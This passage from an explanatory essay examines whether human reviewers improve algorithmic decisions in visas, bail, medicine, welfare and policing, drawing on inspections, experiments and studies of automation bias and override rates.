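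Meta's figures are weaker evidence about thresholds than Albright's. Meta relaxed some of its speech rules at the same time, and a post that no longer breaks a rule can't count as a missed violation. There was no comparison group, and Meta produced both figures itself.

### Red, amber and green visas

A queue formally settles less than a cutoff or a default, because the official who handles each case can still decide either way. From 2015 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" that rated each visa application green, amber or red for its supposed risk, based on yes/no questions. An officer then decided the application. Canada also triages visa applications with software.

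The independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, Bolt (2017), in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, reported how the Croydon office handled applications for visit visas in January and February 2017:

| Rating | Decisions expected per officer per day | Applications | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 13,560 | 3.64% |
| Amber | 35 | 3,662 | 18.92% |
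| Red | 25 | 6,421 | 51.41% |

The colour therefore determined how long an officer could spend on an application. It also affected what the officer would know, because staff made extra checks on amber and red cases, such as verifying documents, phoning employers and interviewing sponsors. Managers had to check decisions that departed from the rating, such as refusing a green application or granting a red one, but not decisions to grant a green one. In those two months, five managers had over 3,600 such departures to deal with.

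The refusal rates can't show how much of the difference the colours caused. The tool may have been good at picking out weak applications. Officers may have read red files looking for reasons to refuse them, which Bolt called the risk of confirmation bias. Or the extra checks may have uncovered problems that officers would also have found in green files if they had looked. Staff told the inspectors that the rating was only a guide and usually correct. But when inspectors disputed certain decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify those decisions.

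The Home Office could have tested this by hiding the colours from officers, giving a random selection of green files the same checks as red ones, and comparing the refusals. DWP already hides its risk ratings from reviewers.

The inspectorate mainly doubted how officers reviewed the applications that the tool favoured. Bolt (2020), in *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme*, was confident that officers did not automatically refuse red applications. He was less sure that they assessed each green one on its merits, since Croydon staff said they granted 99.5 percent of green applications and officers were expected to decide 54 a day. The Home Office had strongly rejected his earlier warning that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool". If officers approved green applications without assessing them individually, the Home Office had largely settled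 those cases when it designed the tool's questions.

Managers' checks changed few decisions. In the first ten months of 2018, Croydon decided 263,140 applications of all kinds. Managers reviewed 33,937 and overturned 706, about 2 percent of those reviewed. The rate had been 11 percent in 2017, so a single year's figure does not reliably show how strict the checks were.

Nationality was one of the factors behind the colours, and according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), applicants whose nationality was on a "suspect" list automatically got a red rating. A nationality could get onto the list because of many "adverse events", which included refused applications as well as visa overstays. Officers refused red applications far more often, and these refusals helped to keep the nationality on the list, so later applicants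 were rated red partly because earlier ones had been. An officer who decided every file fairly on the evidence could still have added to this, because red files got more checks.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the legal campaign group Foxglove challenged the tool in court as discriminatory and irrational. The Home Office stopped using it on August 7, 2020, before a hearing (Euronews, *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge*, 2020). The government's lawyers wrote that the redesign did not mean the home secretary accepted the allegations (Civil Service World, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*). No judge ruled on whether the colours had influenced decisions, so the case shows that the design was hard to defend, but not how many people it harmed.

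The replacement was also a queue. At first, staff sorted applications by four criteria, including previous travel and the cost of the trip compared with income. Applications that met at least three went to a junior officer and the rest to a more senior one. In October 2021, the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities that officers could examine more rigorously, under a ministerial authorisation.

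Bolt's successor, Neal (2023), found in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that officers were, overall, deciding applications on their individual merits. Inspectors sampled 100 applications and in 81 percent of them were completely satisfied that there was no evidence that the sorting had affected the outcome. From the files, they could identify a badly reasoned refusal but not what a different officer with more time would have decided. They did not measure whether the new system influenced officers less than the old one, though a Home Office manager told them that it did, and that under the old one "red was refuse and green was issue".

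Sorting had become hurried manual work. Staff had to upload 70 applications a day in Croydon and 50 in Liverpool, typing in details such as income by hand. One told Neal's inspectors, "We are not reading the information – we are just looking for trigger words". Some of the officers deciding cases said they were correcting more and more routing errors. At one office, staff had noticed that officers often reclassified supposedly simple applications from certain visa centres as complex. The staff began sending every application from those centres to senior officers, however the software had classified them, although no published policy allowed it.

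## Whether reviewers correct the system's mistakes

One version of the worked example for Marta's city assumed that reviewers were right every time they overturned a recommendation. Real reviewers let some wrong recommendations through and overturn some right ones. Whether review makes decisions more accurate depends on which mistake they make more often, which depends heavily on how often the software is wrong.

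Suppose a reviewer spots 80 percent of the software's errors but also overturns 5 percent of its correct recommendations. The table shows how her review affects 1,000 decisions.

| Software's error rate | Errors without review | Errors she catches | Correct decisions she overturns | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 240 | 35 | 95 |
| 6% | 60 | 48 | 47 | 59 |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | about 50 | about 52 |

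She is equally skilled in every row. When the software is often wrong she removes two-thirds of the errors, and when it is nearly always right she multiplies them by five. If e is the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that she catches and f the share of its correct recommendations that she overturns, review reduces errors only when

e > f / (f + c)

For this reviewer the break-even error rate is 0.05/0.85, or about 6 percent. The formula weights all errors equally, so an agency that cares more about wrong refusals than wrong payments might still want her to review refusals when the software's error rate is lower. It also assumes, optimistically, that she stays equally alert when errors are rare.

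Review can therefore help most where the software's recommendations are often wrong. This can be true of the flagged cases even if the software is accurate overall. Under the strict cutoff in Marta's city, 65 percent of the recommended refusals were mistakes.

### Following bad advice

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when a program that people trust begins to fail. Each of 48 physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of a program's recommendations. The researchers told the physicians that the program had been 96 percent accurate in tests, but they had edited its recommendations so that 90 percent were correct for the first ten recordings, 60 percent for the next ten, 50 percent for the ten after that, and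 none for the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first ten recordings to 58 percent in the last. Half of the recordings were normal, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent. Half of the physicians classified each recording alone before they saw the recommendation, and these first answers did not become less accurate, so neither tiredness nor harder recordings explains the fall. Once the program began to fail, the physicians did worse with it than alone. They rejected some of its recommendations, since someone who always followed it would have scored zero at the end. But afterwards only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the program had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked whether it had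 changed.

Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. The participants also had no patient to examine, and a real program would rarely fail so quickly or so completely. Physicians might find a slower failure harder to notice, but they might also have other evidence of it.

Radiologists did worse still in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes. Twenty-seven of them rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3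 to 45.5 percent. The suggestions did not come from a real product and were wrong far more often than a hospital would probably accept, so the figures can't be applied directly to clinics.

Results like these support Green's low opinion of human review, which he based on earlier evidence. The EDPS (2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, also calls many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions overly optimistic.

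### Overturning good advice

It is harder to measure how often reviewers reject good recommendations, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had accepted them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) estimates this for bail, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A risk tool recommended detention in about 16 percent of cases and release in the rest. The judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of those to release.

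Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants. The researchers compared the share of those 80 who missed court or were arrested again with the share among the 80 whom the tool rated least risky. They kept the number of releases the same because a judge who releases more people will see more of them get into trouble, even if she chooses them well. The judge detained some defendants whom the tool would have released, so the researchers didn't know how those defendants would have behaved. However, the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

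On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

These results depend on how the missing outcomes are estimated. Several other methods gave similar results, but if the researchers had ignored the random assignment and made only the most extreme assumptions about the people in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent. The comparison also assumes that judges aim only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests. The law in that city limits judges to this aim, but a judge who released a riskier defendant so the defendant could look after his children would be counted as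 making a mistake.

The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The study therefore gives more reason to doubt quick reviews on paper than to doubt a judge who spends an hour on a case.

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and a Spanish university tested whether professionals correct discriminatory advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports their experiment with 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some chose alone, while others had advice from a "fair" program that did not use gender or nationality, or from a "generic"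 one that used both and strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of program they had and paid them more if an applicant they chose performed well.

Participants followed the discriminatory program as often as the fair one. Without a program, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair program removed the advantage for women but not for Germans, while the discriminatory program gave the advantage to men instead of women. Participants' own preferences affected their choices just as much with a program as without one.

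Yet neither program had much influence on individual choices. Even when the program rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either program, and because they did not, they earned no more than the people who chose alone. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the problem as aversion to algorithms, where people discount a program's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. Participants probably prevented much of the discrimination that the generic program would have caused on its own, but they did so by ignoring most of its advice, and they ignored the fair program's advice just as much.

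According to the Commission's account of the EU Policy Lab study *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), individual overseers are not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The account recommends a system that deals with the biases of both people and software.

### Who should defer to whom

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Vaccaro and colleagues express the differences in standard deviations to combine results from tasks that use different scales.

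People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. An agency that compares its staff's performance before and after they get software can therefore report an improvement even if the software would have done better without the staff.

The average combines two opposite results. In experiments where people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but where the AI did better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. They cite an earlier study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73 percent accurate at each of two tasks. People identified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews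 with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, still below the AI's 73 percent.

This fits the formula above. A weak reviewer catches fewer errors and overturns more correct recommendations, so the software has to be wrong more often before her review helps. The experiments end in mid-2023, and software has improved a lot since. Reviewers are now more likely to check a system that outperforms them overall, so they need some particular advantage over it to improve its decisions.

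Most of the pooled experiments used tasks that were convenient for researchers, with participants ranging from doctors to students and online workers. They measured performance only on what the researchers chose to score, so they would show no benefit from a hearing that gave Marta reasons but left the accuracy of decisions unchanged.

### Staff who caught errors

The best-known evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls to a child-maltreatment hotline and use a software-generated risk score to help decide whether the county should look into each report. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used a glitch that made the software show staff miscalculated scores for some cases. Staff decisions moved closer to the software's assessments after the county introduced it, so staff were not ignoring it, but they were less likely to follow it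 when the score was wrong.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), a paper on college admissions, summarises this research and reports that staff were less likely to follow wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation. The evidence is unusually good because the mistakes happened by accident, in real cases, and the staff didn't know they were taking part in a study. They could still have followed many of the wrong scores, however.

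Cheng and colleagues studied workers at the same hotline and found that they reduced racial disparities. Lee and colleagues report that the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward would have been 20 percent if the county had followed the algorithm alone, and that the workers' judgment narrowed it to 9 percent. The smaller gap counts against the idea that reviewers merely approve what the software produces. It does not prove that their decisions were more accurate, because that depends on which children were in danger.

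Discretion can also widen such gaps. Lee and colleagues cite a paper by Albright on Kentucky's bail reform, which found that judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave young defendants lighter sentences than their high risk scores suggested. Whether that was a mistake is debatable, because a young person may be more likely to reoffend and also deserve more leniency, and the score covers only the likelihood of reoffending.

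### When a different score changes nothing

In the Allegheny study, staff responded to wrong scores. Lee and colleagues instead tested in an experiment whether it matters which of two reasonable scores a reviewer sees. Two models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular person, perhaps because their builders used records from different years. If reviewers follow whatever score they see, an applicant's chances depend partly on an arbitrary choice made before she applied.

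The experiment covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Lee and colleagues trained two models, one on the previous year's applications and one on the previous two years'. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10 for likelihood of admission, and their scores differed for 73 percent of applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Nobody used the score as a cutoff, and the officers also read essays and recommendation letters.

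When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effect didn't grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened. Lee and colleagues conclude that their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point.

The university admitted only about 4 percent of the applicants about whom the models disagreed, so an effect of one percentage point, though small in most settings, would improve such an applicant's chances by around a quarter. The researchers also found no effect among applicants who scored 9 or 10 on at least one model, whose chances were much better.

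The paper warns against taking this as proof of good oversight. The experiment can't show whether officers considered the score and sensibly disregarded small differences or hardly looked at it. It also didn't test whether officers noticed errors, because neither score was known to be wrong and admissions has no agreed right answer to compare them with. Both models could also share a bias from the university's old decisions that no officer corrected.

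If Marta's city ran the same experiment, a null result would be reassuring because her claim wouldn't depend on which of two models the city had bought. But it wouldn't show whether the investigator was any good.

### What reviewers need

The successful reviewers in these studies tended to have information that the software lacked. In the bail study, the better judges used the information in the tool, such as past arrests, in much the same way as the others, but in a survey they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the tool used. The worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and too much on facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. Both groups received the same kind of report and most of the judges used it badly, so extra information is not enough.

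The physicians listening to heart sounds had only the recording, a picture of it and a few facts about the patient. They could replay the recording as often as they liked, so more time would probably not have helped much. None of these studies gave some reviewers more time than others, so we can't tell from them how much time review needs. An investigator in Marta's city would learn about the frozen bank account if she had an hour to phone the claimant, but she would learn little by spending that hour on the software's inputs.

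Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. A typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the papers gave such feedback in any condition. When people received it, they and the AI together tended to beat whichever of the two did better alone by 0.12 standard deviations, but they tended to fall short by 0.17 without it.

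Those two numbers are uncertain enough that either could be zero. The difference was larger in experiments where the AI explained its advice, from a gain of 0.30 with feedback to a loss of 0.31 without it. This may be because explanations make even wrong advice more convincing, and people learn to tell good explanations from bad ones only if they see the results. But no experiment in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference.

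Many officials get little or misleading feedback. Marta's investigator may never hear that an appeals officer reversed the decision. A bail judge hears about her mistaken releases but not her mistaken detentions. After hearing a case in which one defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, the worse judges jailed many more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in results. Agencies could provide better feedback by fully investigating a random sample of decisions, including refusals that nobody appealed, and sending each reviewer the results. The EU Policy Lab also recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

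The freedom to disagree also matters, but formal permission is not enough. Allegheny's staff disagreed even though they had to persuade a supervisor. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they reject the software's advice.

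Elections put similar pressure on judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. This fits Albright's view that a recommendation affects the consequences a judge faces for a decision.

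More freedom would not have improved most of the judges in the bail study, though, since they could already override the tool for any reason. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits everyone. An agency might give its best reviewers wide discretion and restrict the others, but it would first have to identify them. To do this, the researchers needed an average of about 600 cases per judge, near-random assignment and a good measure of the outcome. A benefits office could easily assign files at random, but it would still need to find out which refused claims had been valid.

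### Training and deciding first

Lawmakers and agencies often propose training as the remedy. The city in the bail study had trained all of its judges in how the risk scores worked, but most still made poor decisions when they overrode the tool. The judges who overrode it well had about as many years on the bench as those who didn't. The one notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

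Training in what to look for might work better than training in how the software works. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider a defendant's finances when they set money bail, but haven't tested this. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study similarly asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation. Given Berger and colleagues' results, practice on cases with known answers may also be worth testing.

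Another common proposal, which Green also mentions, is to make reviewers reach their own decision before they see the software's, so that they don't start with the recommendation and look for reasons to agree with it. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help and randomly assigned half of their physicians to classify each recording before seeing the program's answer, but it did not help. On the last ten recordings, when every recommendation was wrong, the physicians who decided first were 52 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first.

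As the program got worse, physicians who decided first became less sure of their own answers even before seeing its recommendation, although those answers were as accurate as before. They had been told the program was 96 percent accurate, so when they kept disagreeing with it, many may have concluded that they were the ones making mistakes. The researchers offer this explanation tentatively. Each group had 24 people, and the mismatched pictures in the last ten recordings may have affected the two groups differently. Telling physicians that the program's accuracy could change, or not quoting a figure at all, might have produced a different result.

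The evidence from health care more broadly is mixed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a review by Liu and colleagues that pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than teams in which the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. This comparison doesn't directly test having clinicians decide before they see the AI's output, but it suggests that keeping the two judgments apart doesn't always help.

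Even if deciding first doesn't improve the final answers, it leaves a record of what people thought without the software. The physicians' first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, while the program went from mostly right to always wrong. A hospital that compared the two would have seen them diverge sharply within a few dozen recordings, although most of the physicians noticed nothing. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, may be better placed to detect such failures than a doctor treating patients under time pressure.

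## Whether review wins acceptance without improving decisions

Agencies might keep reviewers who rarely improve decisions because people object less to an outcome that an official has signed. Critics who suspect this usually claim that reviewers change almost nothing, make people more willing to accept the result, and take the blame when it is wrong. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a careful reviewer can still be unfairly blamed for a wrong result.

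### Officials who nearly always agree

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help they could apply for, and those in the third had access to hardly any. A clerk entered answers to a fixed list of questions, the program worked out a profile, and the clerk could accept or change it. Clerks had to justify a change but not an acceptance, and they changed fewer than 4 percent of the profiles.

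*Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes clerks using the profiles in different ways. Many let the computer decide, others treated the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. A clerk could adjust a profile by choosing different answers and accepting the result, which would not count as a change. The 4 percent figure therefore probably understates the clerks' influence, though it's unclear by how much.

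Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks, including the risk that an inmate will reoffend. The estimate feeds into decisions on prison leave and parole. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, about 100 of the tool's 750 users are "validators", who decide whether the risk level fits the inmate. A senior justice department official said the validators agreed with the tool "in 95% of cases, if not more".

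Spanish police use another system, VioGén, to estimate the risk that a man will attack a woman again. The risk level determines what protection she gets. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95 percent of cases. That figure may be old, since reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms, attributes the same number to a 2014 study. Officers also have less freedom than the Catalan validators. According to Martínez Cristóbal's *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (2026), officers may raise the risk level but never lower it, and must write an additional report explaining why they disagree. So the 95 percent includes any cases in which an officer thought the score was too high but could not lower it.

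### What an override rate leaves out

Reviewers with the same override rate can leave very different numbers of errors. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each override 5 percent. If one overrides exactly the 50 wrong recommendations, no errors remain. If the other overrides 50 at random, she will probably correct two or three mistakes and spoil 47 or 48 good recommendations, leaving about 95 errors. A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, and most of them did worse than the tool.

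Agreeing with a tool nearly every time is more reasonable if the tool is good. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* quotes the criminologist Juanjo Medina, who has compared such instruments and considers VioGén "among the best things available". But an officer who trusts it will also accept its worst mistakes. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that VioGén rated Lobna Hemid low-risk in Madrid in 2022. The officer was allowed to raise the level, but the police accepted it and sent her home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. One death can't show whether officers would do better without the program, and the same article reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall.

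The evidence on RisCanvi is mixed. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) found that people predicted reoffending more accurately with the help of a machine-learning version of the tool. Participants ranged from online recruits to professionals who work with RisCanvi. Castillo, writing for ICREA, a Catalan research institution, calls the existing tool about as accurate as human experts and usually more lenient. But in official figures from 2014, more than four in five inmates it rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. Officials later moved the cutoffs to reduce these false alarms. According to Martínez Cristóbal, an audit published in 2024 found that the full version of the tool then missed 72 percent of the inmates at risk of violent reoffending.

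That audit also suggests a way to check the validators. Euronews (2024) reports that the tool failed to recognise that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. Validators who assessed inmates themselves should have disagreed with the tool more often about this group, and the prison service could check whether they did. It could also compare how often validators agreed with the tool before and after it moved the cutoffs. If they agreed 95 percent of the time in both periods, they were probably accepting whatever rating the cutoffs produced.

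Reviewers' high agreement with automated results is hardest to justify in Poland, where clerks accepted more than 96 percent of the profiles without evidence that they were right. The law required help that was "appropriate" to each person's needs, but the ministry never tested whether the profiles reflected those needs or people's chances of finding work. It adjusted the formula until about 60 percent of people fell into the middle profile and 20 percent into each of the others.

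### Measuring whether reviewers review

Agencies could learn more by planting errors. Marta's city could add files with deliberately wrong recommendations to the investigator's queue, and stop them before they affected anyone. If the investigator corrected 30 out of 100, her true rate would probably be between 20 and 40 percent, which is precise enough to distinguish her from someone who signs everything. The city would also need to include correct recommendations, to see how many she overturned. These rates are c and f in the formula for whether review reduces errors. But the city can plant only the kinds of mistakes it has thought of, and reviewers who know about the test may be unusually careful.

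Review times are easier to collect but show less. With forty files in an eight-hour day, the investigator has 12 minutes for each. If she approves a refusal in 30 seconds, she hasn't read six months of bank statements, but if she takes the full 12 minutes, she may have read them or been on the phone about another case.

The city could also have a second official decide some of the same files without seeing the software's recommendation. Suppose each official, working alone, decides 90 percent of claims correctly. They would then agree with even perfect software only 90 percent of the time. If they approve 96 percent of its recommendations, seeing those recommendations must be changing some of their decisions. That would be an improvement if the software were perfect, but the city would have to check the disputed files to find out whether it was.

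Courts have addressed the same problem with less information. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court found it enough that judges could depart from the score, while the Amsterdam court expected Uber to prove that its reviewers were qualified.

### Whether a human role raises acceptance

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 292 people chose whether to rely on an algorithm or an equally accurate participant for predictions. Some had to hand over the prediction completely, while others could adjust the recommendation. Overall, people chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time, and being able to adjust the recommendation raised that share by 7 percentage points. But they were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate, which made their decisions less accurate.

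This is the clearest evidence that a human role can raise acceptance while making decisions worse. However, the people who accepted the algorithm in this experiment were the ones supervising it, so they were more like a benefits department deciding whether to buy software than like Marta, who has to live with the outcome. The algorithm was also no better than the human alternative, so persuading more people to use it did not improve accuracy. If an agency's software were much better than its staff, wider use might make up for some bad adjustments. Sele and Chugunova say the balance probably depends on how reliable the software is, how expert the reviewer is, and whether the reviewer can see the information behind a recommendation.

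Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people to imagine being on the receiving end of a city's software for detecting illegal holiday rentals. In one version the software sent the owner a warning letter by itself, and in the other an official evaluated its output and decided whether to send one. Participants who read about the official rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. They also considered the decision-maker more competent and more honest, which seemed to account for the higher fairness rating. They still didn't think it had the owners' interests at heart, rating its benevolence at −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 without the official.

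Earlier experiments gave weaker results. Yurrita and colleagues cite two, one by Wang and colleagues and one of their own, that found no significant difference in perceived fairness between software alone and software with human involvement. In a third, by Nagtegaal, a human role helped with simple decisions, but with complex ones only when participants could compare the options side by side. Yurrita and colleagues think their result may differ because their official made every decision, whereas officials in the earlier experiments mostly supervised. If so, people respond to what the official does as well as to having one involved. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

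An official's involvement can even reduce acceptance. In a study of China's COVID-19 Health Code, which determined who had to quarantine, researchers asked respondents about quarantine decisions made when the respondents were confident that they posed no risk. Respondents were less likely to call a decision reasonable if officials had taken part than if the software had decided alone, possibly because they suspected the officials of bad judgment or favouritism.

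### Officials who only appear to decide

Yurrita and colleagues told their participants that the official really decided. Claimants usually can't check this. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, therefore separate whether a person has real influence over a decision from whether a person appears to:

| | A person has influence | Nobody has influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to decide** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
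| **Software appears to decide** | Faux automation | Full automation |

Designers call a feature "skeuomorphic" when it imitates an older object, as a phone camera's shutter sound does. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues apply the term to a vehicle registration clerk who tells a driver that the insurance card must be on paper. The driver thinks a good argument might help, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception. They call this a bait-and-switch because the clerk's presence calms people without giving them any recourse. In "faux automation", by contrast, people blame software for what hidden workers did. Social media users who think that software moderates everything may complain about the wrong thing.

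They also see a harm to democracy, because citizens who believe that officials decide have no reason to ask whether they want software to decide instead. But Brennan-Marquez and colleagues don't think that involving a person with no power over the decision is always a deception that should be removed. Many patients want a person to tell them that they are dying, though the person can't change the prognosis. Marta's investigator is different, because a claimant who gets a letter from an investigator will reasonably assume that the investigator could have decided otherwise.

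### Who takes the blame

EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, points out that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas in Elish's "moral crumple zone" the operator protects the technology by taking the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, bases the idea on accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of an Air France jet in 2009, and on the media coverage that followed. Much of the blame for both fell on operators who had only limited control. Because Elish chose well-known accidents, her cases show that this happens but not how often.

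Clyde makes a similar complaint about content moderators in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021). Companies expect moderators to take responsibility for decisions but give them detailed instructions and no power over the system.

In Detroit, a detective faced discipline after relying on a false facial recognition match. Martínez Cristóbal describes almost the opposite pattern in Spain, where agreeing with the software is said to protect the official. An official who follows the software and turns out to be wrong can treat the harm as a statistical error or a fault in the procedure, but one who wrongly overrides it takes the blame alone. Albright explained the behaviour of Kentucky's judges in much the same way.

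Both accounts may be right about different cases. The Detroit police chief could say that the detective should have investigated further before making an arrest, but an officer who accepted a VioGén score is harder to accuse of skipping a step. If so, whether reviewers take the blame depends partly on whether the rules require them to do more than read the score.

An experiment could test this by describing the same harmful decision to different groups, with an official who follows the software, an official who overrides it, or no official. Participants would then divide the blame among the agency, the developer and, where there is one, the official. The version with no official matters most for the critics' claim, because without it the experiment couldn't show whether an official takes blame away from the agency or only receives some as well.

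The official's signature can also make a score harder to challenge. AlgorithmWatch reports that an inmate would find it very difficult to appeal a RisCanvi result, because judges consider the prison administration the decision-maker. The law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 of the GDPR "has a big hole" in such cases. The later SCHUFA ruling may have narrowed this gap, since a score can now count as a decision if people rely on it heavily.

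Austria's employment service used its staff in a similar way when it fell back on calling its algorithm a "second opinion", which made staff responsible for the results. A second opinion is useful only to someone who has already formed their own, so the service could have supported this description by having staff record their assessments before seeing the algorithm's and publishing how often the two differed.

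### Acceptance that people have reason to give

Someone who values review for its own sake can agree with much of this and still deny that review merely wins acceptance. If Marta explains about her frozen account, and an investigator listens and tells her why the refusal stands, she may accept it more readily than if a machine had sent it by letter. She isn't being fooled, because she has received something Waldron thinks an official owes her. *Fair governance with humans and machines* offers two reasons for taking people's sense of fairness seriously: democratic governments should respond to what citizens want from a procedure, and people who feel fairly treated may be more willing to comply. If people couldn't tell the difference, the second reason would justify a reviewer with no power just as well as one who could change the decision.

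But people may not need a human to feel fairly treated. In an experiment with 4,250 participants on public decisions such as university admissions and daycare places, giving reasons made decisions seem fairer whether a person or a machine had made them. Reasons that were specific enough to the individual closed most of the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine decisions. Marta might be satisfied with a good explanation from software, although the experiment didn't ask participants to argue back.

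Researchers could test whether acceptance is earned by varying what the reviewer does separately from what the claimant is told about it. Some refused claimants would get a reviewer who reads their explanation and can change the decision, while others would get one who can only confirm it. Both groups would get the same letter at first. If they accepted the refusal equally often, their acceptance would come from the letter rather than the review. The researchers would then tell everyone how long the reviewer spent on the file, whether she could have changed the outcome, and how often she does. Claimants who had a real hearing would have little reason to change their minds, even if the reviewer overrides only 4 percent of recommendations. If claimants withdraw their acceptance when they learn that nobody could have helped them, the agency had obtained it by misleading them.

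Marta's city could run a simple version of this without researchers. Its refusal letters now tell claimants that an investigator has examined their case. The city could add that the investigator had about 12 minutes for the case and has never phoned a claimant, then see how many more people appeal.

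## Whether individual cases expose faults in the system

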